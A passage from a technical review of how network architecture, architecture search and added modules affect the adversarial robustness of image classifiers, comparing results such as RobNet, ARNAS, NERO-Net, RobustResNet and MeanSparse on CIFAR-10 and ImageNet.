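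That conclusion doesn't separate the effect of wiring from that of size, because each added convolution also adds parameters. When Guo and colleagues grouped designs by number of convolutions, the designs with more convolutions were clearly more robust. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since skip connections have no parameters and most of their weights in the classifier must have been positive too. The 98.7% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it was measured on the same 600 designs that the classifier learned from, which excluded the 400 in the middle that would have been hardest to sort.

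A second finding is that, in designs with few or a moderate number of convolutions, robust accuracy was higher when a larger share of them lay on edges between consecutive nodes rather than on edges that skip ahead. The pattern was not clear in the largest designs, so it is mainly useful for networks that must stay small.

Finally, Guo and colleagues let every cell in the network differ. This made the search space too large to sample well, so they needed a quick way to reject poor candidates. For each cell, they computed a matrix of how its input and output maps vary together, once for clean images and once for adversarial ones. In a sample of 50 designs, the two matrices were more similar in the deeper cells of designs that lost less accuracy under attack. They discarded designs with large differences between the matrices and trained the rest further. The network they chose this way is RobNet-free.

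The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. DenseNet-121 is a hand-designed network in which each layer feeds many later ones.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.4% | 45.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.7% | 47.5% |
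| RobNet-small | 4.4 million | 78.1% | 48.1% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 million | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 million | 85.7% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free beats the best hand-designed network by 5.1 points with fewer parameters. DenseNet-121 beats a WideResNet five times its size, which fits the finding about dense connections. RobNet-free also beats ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes.

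Guo and colleagues used the same training recipe and attacks for every network, and the RobNets had no advantage in size. However, a shared recipe can still suit some designs better than others. Ou and colleagues later compared many of the same networks using their own recipe. Under the same 100-step attack, DenseNet-121's accuracy rose to 49.9% and RobNet-free's fell to 51.1%, so the gap shrank from 5.1 points to 1.2. Most of RobNet-free's advantage therefore disappeared with the change of recipe. Under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack, the gap was 1.1 points.

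### Searches guided by gradients

Later searches mostly follow DARTS and adjust the architecture by gradient descent. Hosseini and colleagues report that the network one such search, DSRNA, found with the certified bound has 97.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and keeps 59.9% under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. They describe training it for 600 passes through the data and don't mention adversarial examples. Both accuracies are higher than the averages for the adversarially trained models in Bunzel's survey, although those models were attacked with AutoAttack.

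There are good reasons to doubt the 59.9%. The tests used PGD, FGSM and one other attack, which all follow gradients, so gradient masking could have defeated them. Hosseini and colleagues ran FGSM with a budget of 2/255, but the RobNet scores they list for comparison are identical to those Guo and colleagues published for 8/255. The certificates are also much weaker than the measured accuracy suggests. On average, they guarantee the label only up to a change of 0.0049 per value, or about 1.2 of the 255 colour steps. This is twice the figure for RobNet-large, but less than a sixth of the usual budget.

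Ou and colleagues put DSRNA and other searched networks through the same adversarial training and then ran AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | How people chose the design | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 11.2 million | 84.1% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 7.0 million | 86.0% | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| P-DARTS | Search for clean accuracy | 3.4 million | 85.4% | 50.9% | 48.5% |
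| DSRNA | Search for robustness | 2.0 million | 80.9% | 48.9% | 44.9% |
| RobNet-free | Search for robustness | 5.6 million | 85.0% | 51.1% | 48.6% |
| RACL | Search for robustness | 3.6 million | 84.0% | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| AdvRush | Search for robustness | 4.2 million | 85.6% | 52.6% | 49.3% |
| NADAR | Search for robustness | 4.4 million | 86.2% | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| ABanditNAS | Search for robustness | 5.2 million | 90.6% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
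| ARNAS | Search for robustness | 4.5 million | 85.9% | 55.4% | 52.7% |

P-DARTS, a search method that does not take attacks into account, found a network as robust as RobNet-free and RACL. DSRNA did worse than P-DARTS, although the version tested here has only 2.0 million parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the original paper. ABanditNAS kept 81.3% accuracy under FGSM, by far the highest score, but only 16.0% under AutoAttack, so it seemed robust only because some attacks failed to find adversarial examples.

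ARNAS, the search that Ou and colleagues propose, performs best. Most earlier searches repeat one main type of cell throughout the network, while ARNAS designs one type for the first two thirds and another for the last third. It also treats clean and robust accuracy as separate goals, whereas earlier methods add the two losses together with a fixed weight.

A fixed sum can improve one goal at the expense of the other. Suppose a search has two architecture weights, and the gradient of the clean loss is (4, 0) while that of the adversarial loss is (−1, 1). The sum is (3, 1), and a small step against it lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. ARNAS instead takes the mixture

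γ · (4, 0) + (1 − γ) · (−1, 1)

and picks the γ between 0 and 1 that makes the result shortest. Here γ is about 0.23 and the mixture is about (0.15, 0.77). A small step against this direction lowers both losses by the same amount. If the shortest mixture has length zero, no direction improves both, and the search stops there.

ARNAS leads P-DARTS by 4.1 points and the next-best robust search by 2.2. The recipe and the attack were the same for all, and the parameter counts are similar, but ARNAS needs 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 0.55 billion for P-DARTS and 0.70 billion for NADAR. It needs more because it has more channels in its early layers, where the feature maps are largest. Some of its lead may come from this extra computation rather than from the cells the search found.

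Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary between training runs. When Valentim and colleagues adversarially trained each of two networks ten times, the AutoAttack results for the same design typically varied by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

### How much robust accuracy depends on design alone

A search reports only the designs it selects. To learn how much architecture affects robustness, researchers need results for a whole search space, including the bad designs. Two teams have produced such results for NAS-Bench-201.

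Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 networks after standard training, using FGSM, PGD, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD and Square Attack with budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. To hold size constant, they selected the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40% within this group, and they conclude that changing a network's wiring could potentially double its robustness. In most of the 20 best designs, one convolution followed another instead of running in parallel with it.

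This range is an average over all attacks and budgets, including budgets so small that they hardly damage any network, so it does not show that wiring can double robust accuracy at 8/255. Even at 1/255, the networks that ordinary searches chose for clean accuracy were only about 18% accurate under Auto-PGD. Designs that did well under FGSM on one image dataset tended to do well on the others, but for the stronger attacks the correlation between rankings on different datasets was near zero or negative.

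Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise with adversarial training, using three image datasets and three training runs for each design, which took about 107,000 processor hours in total. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%. That range must refer to their smaller budget of 3/255, since no design exceeded 54% at 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the best design reached 48.2%.

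The two datasets rank designs differently by robustness. The rank correlation between accuracy under PGD after standard training and after adversarial training was only 0.38, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. A design that looks relatively robust after standard training may therefore not be so after adversarial training.

After adversarial training, the designs ranked almost the same by PGD accuracy as by clean accuracy, with a correlation of 0.985. Wu and colleagues then ran several search methods 100 times each on their stored results, looking up 150 designs per run. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen designs under PGD at 8/255.

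| Search method | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search, which changes one operation at a time | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| Best design in the whole space | 48.2% | 48.2% |

Using robustness as the score improved the result by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Even random search came within 1.2 points of the best possible design. Two differentiable methods did much worse. AdvRush, which looks for a smooth loss surface, chose a network that scored 33.0%, and DARTS chose one that scored 21.3%. AdvRush did well in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, so its success seems to depend on the search space.

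The wide range of scores after adversarial training comes largely from designs that are bad at everything. Wu and colleagues grouped the designs by how many of their six edges were missing and selected the most robust design in each group.

| Missing edges | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
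| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

This agrees with the RobNet finding that dense designs are more robust, but clean accuracy also falls as connections are removed. A designer who avoids cells with too few connections gets most of the available robustness without an automated search. The ten best designs in this space also resemble ordinary hand-designed networks, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one.

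These results apply to small convolutional networks built from a single repeated cell with five possible operations. Good designs might differ more in a larger search space, as ARNAS's lead suggests.

### Search and ensembling without adversarial training

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether architecture alone could provide robustness, without adversarial training. They argued that this could not be determined from RobNet, because training the whole supernet on adversarial examples hides what the design contributes.

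They first compared hand-designed networks with networks that earlier searches had found for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the searched networks were mostly better under FGSM. Under ten steps of PGD, their accuracy was 3% to 11%, compared with 20% to 26% for the hand-designed networks. Cells picked at random from the DARTS search space did better than the cell DARTS had chosen, averaging 14.5%, but the results varied widely between draws.

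Devaguptapu and colleagues then built an ensemble from random cells. They trained three small networks of 12, 6 and 2 cells, the same total as one standard DARTS network, and then trained a small network to combine their outputs. The ensemble kept 21.7% accuracy under PGD, about 12 points more than the best single DARTS-type network, and its accuracy varied less between draws. They concluded that the search space is not the source of the vulnerability, and that ensembles can provide robustness "without any form of adversarial training".

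Their own results contradict the practical part of this claim. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 24.3% accuracy in the same test, and its clean accuracy was almost the same as the ensemble's. ResNet-18 has about four times as many parameters, so the ensemble might still use its parameters more efficiently, but it is not more robust than a standard network. Guo and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 45.1% accuracy under an attack with ten times as many steps.

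The attacks also appear to have been too weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with standard training had 0.0% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, so 24.3% after ten steps is surprisingly high. NSGA-Net, a network found by an evolutionary search, had 11.1% accuracy in this study but 0.00% in the 20-step test by Valentim and colleagues, although the two teams may have used different versions of it. On ImageNet, every network was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under PGD. ResNet-18, for example, had 21.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 2.4% under PGD (counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five). Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack, so something must have gone wrong with it. When attacks have not reached full strength, a ranking may reflect which network is hardest for that attack rather than which is most robust.

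### NERO-Net as a test case

NERO-Net, from March 2026, is a more careful attempt at the same goal. Valentim and colleagues gave every candidate standard training, so that any robustness would have to come from the design. They also evolved the whole network instead of a repeated cell, and allowed connections to jump back over up to five layers.

The search started from the architecture of NSGA-Net, which earlier studies had found somewhat resistant to FGSM. In each of 100 generations, the program made four altered copies of the current best network and trained each for 10 to 30 minutes. At first, only clean accuracy counted. Once the population averaged 80%, the score became

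F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A)

where C is clean accuracy and A is accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, counted over the initially correct images. This is a weighted average of the harmonic kind, with 16/17 of the weight on clean accuracy. The winning network, with C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, scored 0.798. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 45% under FGSM would have scored only 0.765, so the search would have rejected it despite its much better result under attack.

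Valentim and colleagues then trained the winning architecture and NSGA-Net ten times each with the same recipes. The table gives the averages on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to perturbations of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. The attack figures use the same count.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net (3.37 million parameters) | NERO-Net (26.72 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
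| Standard | Clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Standard | FGSM, L-infinity | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Standard | PGD, 20 steps, L-infinity | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Standard | PGD, 20 steps, L2 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial | Clean accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | FGSM, L-infinity | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, L-infinity | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial | Two of AutoAttack's attacks, L2 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

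After standard training, the evolved network does better under the attack that guided its evolution but has almost no resistance to 20 steps of PGD. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that calling it robust would be misleading.

They chose FGSM because it takes little compute and because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, which would have left evolution with no differences to select on. The PGD results in the table suggest that they were right about stronger attacks, at least at a budget of 8/255.

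A network can resist FGSM in two ways. Its decision boundary may be far from the images, or its loss may curve so much that FGSM overshoots. Suppose the network gives the wrong label between 2 and 5 colour steps from the image in the direction FGSM picks, but the right one again at 8. FGSM jumps to 8 and fails, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the wrong label on the way. Selection by FGSM favours both kinds of network equally, and the fall from 47.88% to 0.13% suggests that the search mostly found the second kind.

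The data from Jung and colleagues show the same problem in a space where the best possible result is known. They ran a local search guided by accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, and it found designs that averaged 69.1%, almost exactly the best in the space for that attack. Under Auto-PGD at the same perturbation size, these designs had an accuracy of 23.2%, about 4 points higher than designs chosen for clean accuracy, while the best design for that attack reached 54.0%.

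A strong attack with a smaller budget might have guided the search better. At 1/255, the designs that those searches found were still 40% to 48% accurate under PGD, so candidates would not all have scored zero. The extra computation would also have been manageable. Twenty steps of PGD on the 3,500 images used for scoring require at most 70,000 gradient computations, about as many as in 1.6 passes through the training set, and many of the best candidates trained for about 50 passes.

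In NAS-Bench-201, a design's FGSM accuracy after standard training predicts how well it responds to adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two datasets. Clean accuracy after standard training predicts this slightly better, at 0.97, and requires no attack.

Even after adversarial training, NERO-Net scored 6.7 points lower in the L-infinity norm than the network the search started from, despite having about eight times as many parameters. Its accuracy under AutoAttack over all test images was 33.96%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suggest that such a large network needs more training, and that the shared training recipe may suit smaller networks better. This is plausible, since changing the recipe also removed most of RobNet's lead, but they have not yet tested it.

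NERO-Net compared more favourably under L2 attack, where it led NSGA-Net by 10.2 points, although neither the search nor the adversarial training used L2 perturbations. Over all test images, the lead is about 8 points, or roughly 60% to 52%. The L2 test left out FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, but these two together had lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points in the L-infinity test, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the lead. Both networks had the same training recipe and faced the same attack, but they differed in size. Training a version of NSGA-Net enlarged to about 27 million parameters would show whether the lead comes from NERO-Net's evolved design or from its larger size.

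## Which architectural choices help a network that is trained on attacks?

Automated searches have beaten good hand-made designs by at most a few points of robust accuracy, and it is often unclear which part of the winning design helped. Other researchers change one part of a network at a time and give every version the same adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best hand-made changes add up to about 3.5 points under AutoAttack, much less than the gain from more training data and better training recipes. On ImageNet, the best hand-made changes add 6 to 9 points.

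Most of the CIFAR-10 studies start from a wide residual network (WideResNet, or WRN), a chain of blocks that each add their output to their input through a skip connection. The blocks form three stages. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature maps and doubles the number of maps, called channels. Depth is the number of blocks and width is the number of channels. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers, with five blocks in each stage and ten times as many channels as the basic design.

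### Depth and width

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each of its three stages, and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The number of parameters was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and the robustness of networks with about 20 million differed by up to 6 points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, and about half the parameters of the standard WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

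Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. When the researchers cut its width factor from 10 to 4, the network lost 63% of its parameters, and its accuracy under PGD rose from about 52% to 55.0%. Removing the last stage lowered accuracy by 2 points. Doubling all the widths of the narrowed network quadrupled its parameters but added only 0.4 points.

The gains are smaller under AutoAttack, where the doubled network, WRN-34-R, beat the similarly sized WRN-34-12 by 0.6 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. Part of this lead comes from extra computation, because the early stages process larger feature maps. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) count 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. In their tests, WRN-34-R beat WRN-34-12 by 1.3 points, but it beat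 a larger WRN that needs about as many operations by only 0.6. The choice of when to stop training can matter more than this. With standard PGD training, WRN-34-12 scored 49.2% at its best point and 46.1% at the end.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of a small last stage through the Lipschitz constant. They prove that a network with layer widths h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and random weights has an expected Lipschitz constant of at most

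(√h₀ + √h₁)σ₁ · (√h₁ + √h₂)σ₂ · … · (√hₙ₋₁ + √hₙ)σₙ

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the weights in layer j. Wider layers make the factors larger, and deeper networks have more factors. But this is only an upper bound, and it treats σ as independent of width. Designers usually start wider layers with smaller weights, which cancels most of the effect of width. The measurements also fit the theory only in part. Narrowing the second stage lowered the network's measured Lipschitz constant without making it more robust.

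Shihua Huang and colleagues looked for a rule that sets depth and width together. They trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths, and found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or width. The distribution of depth and width across the network's stages mattered more. The best networks had blocks in a ratio of about 2:2:1 across the three stages, and width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. At a fixed amount of computation, robustness peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, and fell quickly beyond that.

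For example, the smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so blocks make up 35/50, or 70%, of the combined total. WRN-70-16 has 33 blocks and width factors that add up to 48, so its share is 41%. A network that followed the new rule but kept the original WRN block was more robust than WRN-70-16 and had one fourteenth as many parameters.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar rule for ImageNet, where residual networks usually have four stages. They divide each stage's width by its depth and average this ratio over all but the last stage. For ResNet-50 the average is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32. The most robust of their randomly sampled networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they too were deeper and narrower than usual. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, also found that four-stage networks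 did best when depth increased from stage to stage and then dropped sharply in the last one.

### The design of the block

A WRN block contains two 3×3 convolutions. Shihua Huang and colleagues tested replacements for this block and combined the best into a design they call RobustResBlock. They first moved the activation function in front of each convolution, which made the ordinary block substantially more robust. The table shows what the other changes added in a network of about 265 million parameters, tested against 40 steps of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a different loss from ordinary PGD.

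| Block | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block, activation first | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck: a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions | 85.5% | 55.1% |
| Same, with the 3×3 convolution split into parallel groups | 85.5% | 55.5% |
| Same, with groups that also feed into one another | 86.3% | 56.9% |
| Same, with residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.6% | 57.8% |

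Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network to get a weight s between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channel by that weight. The standard form made the bottleneck network slightly less robust. Shihua Huang and colleagues suspected that it suppressed some channels too much, so they added a skip connection around it, which multiplies each channel by 1 + s instead and so never scales a channel down to zero. This version raised accuracy under the C&W attack by 0.5 to 1 point.

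Peng and colleagues found that ordinary SE helps on ImageNet, adding 2.1 points under PGD. They attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio r, which determines how small the inner network is. In their tests on a WRN, robustness fell as r rose, and SE became harmful only when r exceeded 32. But Shihua Huang and colleagues found that SE was harmful at r = 16, so the ratio cannot fully explain the disagreement.

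RobustResNets combine the new block with the scaling rule. The next table compares them with WRNs that need about as much computation. All were trained the same way with TRADES, and the scores are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Operations per image | WRN: parameters | WRN: AutoAttack | RobustResNet: parameters | RobustResNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion | 36.5 million | 51.7% | 19.2 million | 54.4% |
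| About 10 billion | 66.5 million | 52.0% | 39.0 million | 55.5% |
| About 19 billion | 128 million | 52.6% | 75.9 million | 55.8% |
| About 39 billion | 267 million | 52.8% | 147 million | 56.3% |

The smallest RobustResNet beats the largest WRN by 1.6 points with about an eighth of the computation. It also beats AdvRush by 1.5 points, which was the best of three designs from architecture search that the researchers tested at the same scale. This is the clearest evidence that design matters under adversarial training, because the networks were trained with the same recipe and extra computation cannot explain the lead.

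### Activation functions and normalisation

The slope of ReLU, the usual activation function, jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, whereas the slope of a smooth function such as SiLU, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), changes gradually. Advocates of smooth functions often argue that they provide more useful gradients for training.

The evidence for smooth activation functions over ReLU depends on the dataset and the training recipe. When Peng and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SiLU raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 by 3.5 points, and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 2.5. Versions with learnable parameters did no better than plain SiLU. On smaller images, Shihua Huang and colleagues found that ReLU was usually at least as good after 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. SiLU did better on CIFAR-10 when they trained for 400 epochs and averaged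 the network's weights over time.

Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, also affects the comparison. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions worked well only when the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers were exempt from weight decay. A comparison that keeps ReLU's settings can therefore make a smooth function look worse than it is.

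Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images, remains a good default. Under AutoAttack, it gave higher accuracy than instance normalisation, which computes the mean and variance for each image separately. The accuracies were 51.4% and 49.3% on CIFAR-10, and 16.3% and 8.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Group normalisation's results were closer to batch normalisation's, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

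Larger convolution kernels did not generally help either. Shihua Huang and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of four kernel sizes across the three stages. Larger kernels helped only when the researchers enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels, and robustness was worse overall on the enlarged images.

### The first layers

The first layers of an ImageNet network, called the stem, shrink the image before the main stages process it. ResNet-50 does this with a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that halves the height and width again. Many transformers use a patch stem instead, which cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a list of numbers.

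Peng and colleagues compared several stems on the same ResNet-50, using PGD at 4/255. The original stem gave 30.6% robust accuracy, and non-overlapping 4×4 patches gave 31.7%. Accuracy rose as the patches overlapped more, up to 33.2%. A convolutional stem that leaves the second halving of resolution to the first block reached 33.1%. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.5 points and only about 10,000 parameters.

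Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, applied the idea to newer architectures. One was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers and normally starts by dividing the image into 4×4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this first stage, called the stem, with two convolutions, each followed by normalisation and GELU, which added almost no parameters or computation. Earlier work had shown that convolutional stems make standard training more stable, and they expected the same benefit in adversarial training, which is harder. According to Bunzel's figures, one of their ConvNeXt models with this stem has the highest clean accuracy of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, about 81.5%.

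### Combining the changes on ImageNet

The gain from combining changes is not simply the sum of their separate gains. *RobArch* describes three width settings that each improved a network but together made it less robust. When Peng and colleagues applied their changes to ResNet-50 one after another, its accuracy under PGD rose from 30.6% to 39.7%. The new depths and widths added 3.3 points, the stem 1.0, SE 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. The stem change had added 2.5 points on its own, even without the extra width.

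After full adversarial training, the redesigned ResNet-50 reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.0% for the original. The same changes added 6.5 points to ResNet-101 and 6.9 to a wide ResNet with 101 layers. The redesigned ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, scored higher than the original wide network, which has 127 million and reached 42.0%.

The redesigned ResNet-50 also has higher clean accuracy than the original, 70.2% compared with 63.9%. The original kept 55% of its correct answers under attack. If the new network had kept the same share, its robust accuracy would have been 38.4%. Higher clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 3.4 of the 9.2 points, and greater resistance to attack accounts for the rest.

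### Transformers and convolutional networks

Transformers process an image with attention, in which each patch takes in information from other patches according to weights computed from the image. On RobustBench, the most robust ImageNet model is built on Swin-L, a transformer, while the most robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models are wide residual networks. These rankings do not show whether attention helps, because the models also differ in size, training and other components.

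Peng and colleagues found that smooth activation functions, which are common in transformers, made ResNet-50 more robust. Separate patches did worse than overlapping ones. Transformers also use fewer activation functions per block, and reducing the number from three to one lowered average accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 24.8%. A transformer could therefore be more or less robust than a convolutional network for reasons unrelated to attention.

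A fairer test of attention would change only the attention layers. Isotropic ConvNeXt comes close to this by replacing the attention layers of a vision transformer (ViT) with convolutions that treat each channel separately. Singh, Croce and Hein describe it as an intermediate step between ConvNeXt and ViT. Until researchers adversarially train such pairs in the same way and test them against the same attacks, a transformer's leaderboard rank is weak evidence that attention improves robustness.

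### Design compared with data, training and size

Peng and colleagues also tested their design with different amounts of training data. The extra images in the table come from an image generator, so they require no outside photographs. All scores are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training data | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, redesigned | WRN-70-16 | WRN-70-16, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
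| CIFAR-10 only | 48.5% | 52.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Plus 1 million generated images | 61.7% | 65.1% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Plus 50 million generated images | not tested | not tested | 70.7% | 71.1% |

For WRN-70-16, the first million generated images and the accompanying training recipe added 14.8 points, and the other 49 million images added 5.7. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, added 1.7 points without generated images and 3.4 with a million. The redesign added between 0.4 and 3.5 points.

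Only some of the 14.8 points are due to data. Results that Shihua Huang and colleagues collected for WRN-28-10 allow a rough split. Their own baseline recipe gave 51.7%. Another team reached 57.5% with longer training and better image augmentation but no extra images, and a third reached 62.8% with 500,000 extra photographs. A better recipe therefore adds about 6 points and the extra photographs about 5, although the recipes differ in other ways too.

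A better design often helps less as training improves. The gain from the redesign of WRN-70-16 fell from 1.9 points to 1.3 and then to 0.4. The smallest RobustResNet's lead over WRN-28-10 fell from 2.8 points to 1.9 with the better recipe and to 0.9 with the extra photographs. But Peng and colleagues' redesign of WRN-28-10 added 3.5 points both with and without generated images.

Design might matter more on ImageNet, where redesigning ResNet-50 improved robustness more than a fivefold increase in size did. However, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey use no extra data, and more data might shrink the advantage of a better design there too.

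### Modules added to an existing design

Some researchers leave the main network alone and insert a small module that alters its activations. In June 2026, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, proposed one called A3. It sits after the last block and learns a mask that selects some of the channels. It then computes

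f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

where s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ is the total for the selected channels. The module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is 0.67, so the selected channels shrink to 33% of their size and the others to 67%.

During training, the module also makes an amplified copy by multiplying the same channels by 1.67 and 1.33. An added loss term penalises the network whenever the shrunken version does worse on an adversarial example than the amplified copy. Another term brings the scores for clean and adversarial images closer together. Only the shrunken version classifies images after training. The table gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including a test in which Gonçalves and colleagues trained with the module but switched it off afterwards.

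| Network | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.6% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

A3 adds 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. With the module off, 2.4 of those 3.0 points remain, so most of the real gain comes from the new training losses. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD but less than one point under the two attacks that do not rely only on PGD's usual loss. This suggests that the module mainly makes PGD less effective.

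Gonçalves and colleagues chose a differentiable mask to avoid gradient masking, but their main evaluation uses only standard attacks. An adaptive attack could compute adversarial examples with the module off and test them with it on. The mask's formula also includes random noise. If that noise stays on after training, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws.

The comparison with two earlier modules, CAS and CIFS, shows why accuracy under PGD is not enough to judge a defence. Both modules suppress channels that appear to carry non-robust features. CAS raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points and CIFS raised it by 2.2, but they lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 and 0.6 points respectively.

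MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, modifies a trained network by replacing activations close to their channel's mean with the mean itself. If a channel's mean is 2.0 and the method removes variations of up to 0.3, an activation of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while one of 2.5 stays the same. An attacker who relies on many small shifts in activations loses those that stay within that range.

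MeanSparse can also interfere with attacks that use gradients. Inside the band the output is constant, so the gradient through that activation is zero, as with rounding. A suitable adaptive attack would use a substitute gradient (BPDA) or make the adversarial examples on the original network. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and this gives some protection against overestimating robustness. But an AutoAttack score is still weaker evidence for a network with MeanSparse than for the same network without it.

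### The leaderboard and the loss of clean accuracy

A MeanSparse model led each of the four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel surveyed in July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard at that time was from 2024.

| Ranking | Leading model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best standard model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | MeanSparse WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
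| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | MeanSparse WRN-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | MeanSparse WRN-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model in the L-infinity ranking is 4.2 points more robust than the best network that Peng and colleagues trained in 2023. It still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. It also misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best standard model.

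Part of the gap in clean accuracy arises because the best standard models use different architectures. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.7 points behind WRN-40-8, a related network with a published accuracy of 95.3% under standard training. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two networks differ in size and training.

Robust models lose more clean accuracy when there are more classes. Bunzel reports that on CIFAR-100 they average 17.5 points below matched standard networks. This figure is probably too high, because the comparison for the leading model implies a standard accuracy of 95.3%, which is WRN-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100. For the ten models with an exact architectural match, the average loss is 14.0 points. Some of Bunzel's figure captions are also wrong, including one that gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model.

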